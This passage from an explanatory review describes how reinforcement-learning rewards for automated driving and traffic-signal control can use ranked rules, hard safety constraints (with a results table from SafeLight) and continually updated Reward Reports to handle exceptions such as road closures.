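Ranking the car's objectives and setting limits on them can solve this. The car could first keep the risk of collision below an acceptable level, then keep its delay under two minutes, then stay in lane, and then try to save time. It would wait two minutes behind the crash and pass when it was safe, without needing a rule about crashes. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that somebody has to tune each limit, and that a strict order can't treat two objectives as equally important. They recommend rulebooks, which rank rules but allow ties.

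Bogdoll and colleagues built a small set of ranked rules into a reward. Avoiding collisions ranks first, and staying in lane and staying on the road rank equally below it. As the car approaches an obstacle, the program multiplies the two lower-ranked penalties by 0.1. In the example, that cuts the penalty for passing from 80 points to 8, but only near the crash. The reward is still a weighted sum, but its weights change when the program detects an exception.

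In simulated blockages, the rulebook improved the more capable of two learning programs, but only when that program planned a path ahead instead of choosing the steering and acceleration at each moment. Most failures happened because the vehicle returned to its lane too early. The simulator signalled when an obstacle was near, and there was only one kind of exception, which the designers had written in advance.

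### Safety rules for signals

Du and colleagues tested hard rules at junctions. Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *SafeLight*, took rules from a US signal-timing manual, such as one against making drivers turn left through gaps in oncoming traffic when that traffic is fast. One version blocks any signal choice that breaks the rules. Another lets the controller make the choice but lowers its reward. To produce enough collisions to count, the experimenters made simulated drivers more likely to ignore vehicles already in the junction. In one test, the averages over ten runs were as follows:

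| Controller | Average delay | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, no safety rules | 10.66 | 24.5 |
| Learned, unsafe choices blocked | 16.57 | 0.2 |
| Learned, penalty for unsafe choices | 16.60 | 0.0 |
| Learned, earlier weighted sum of delay and safety | 20.02 | 0.8 |
| Fixed timing | 27.38 | 7.0 |

Both versions nearly eliminated collisions and kept delays well below those under fixed timing. The earlier weighted sum worked well when the phases followed a fixed order, but it failed to keep collisions low in another test, where the controller could choose any phase next. Du and colleagues attribute this failure to how its weights were tuned.

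Blocking unsafe choices helps after a closure because the block works regardless of what the policy has learned. But it prevents only what the rules describe. Some of the remaining collisions happened when a driver turned left on green as an oncoming driver came through on yellow, a case the rules had missed. Safety rules also leave most decisions about a closure open. A controller can fill the closed street with cars or give the half-closed approach too little green time without breaking any of them, so it still needs the reward to guide its choice among the permitted options.

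### Revising the reward

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, accept that nobody can specify everything in advance, and propose a document that designers keep updating for as long as a system is in use. Their examples include reports for a chatbot and a traffic-control system. Each report has six sections, which cover basic details, the purpose of the reward, the people and institutions affected, the implementation, the evaluation and the plans for maintenance. The last section lists events that should trigger a review and logs every change.

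A report for a junction might give total waiting time as the reward. It could also list the longest pedestrian wait and the average ambulance delay as figures to monitor outside the reward. Any closure in which an operator overrides the signal could trigger a review. After the signal first filled a closed street with traffic, the engineers would record the failure, add a measure of the road ahead and retrain the controller.

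Reviewing the reward after each serious closure would help with the next similar closure but not the current one. A junction with three serious closures a year would provide only three reviews, but 500 such junctions sharing a log would provide 1,500. Gilbert and colleagues illustrate how to write the reports but don't test whether keeping them leads to better rewards.
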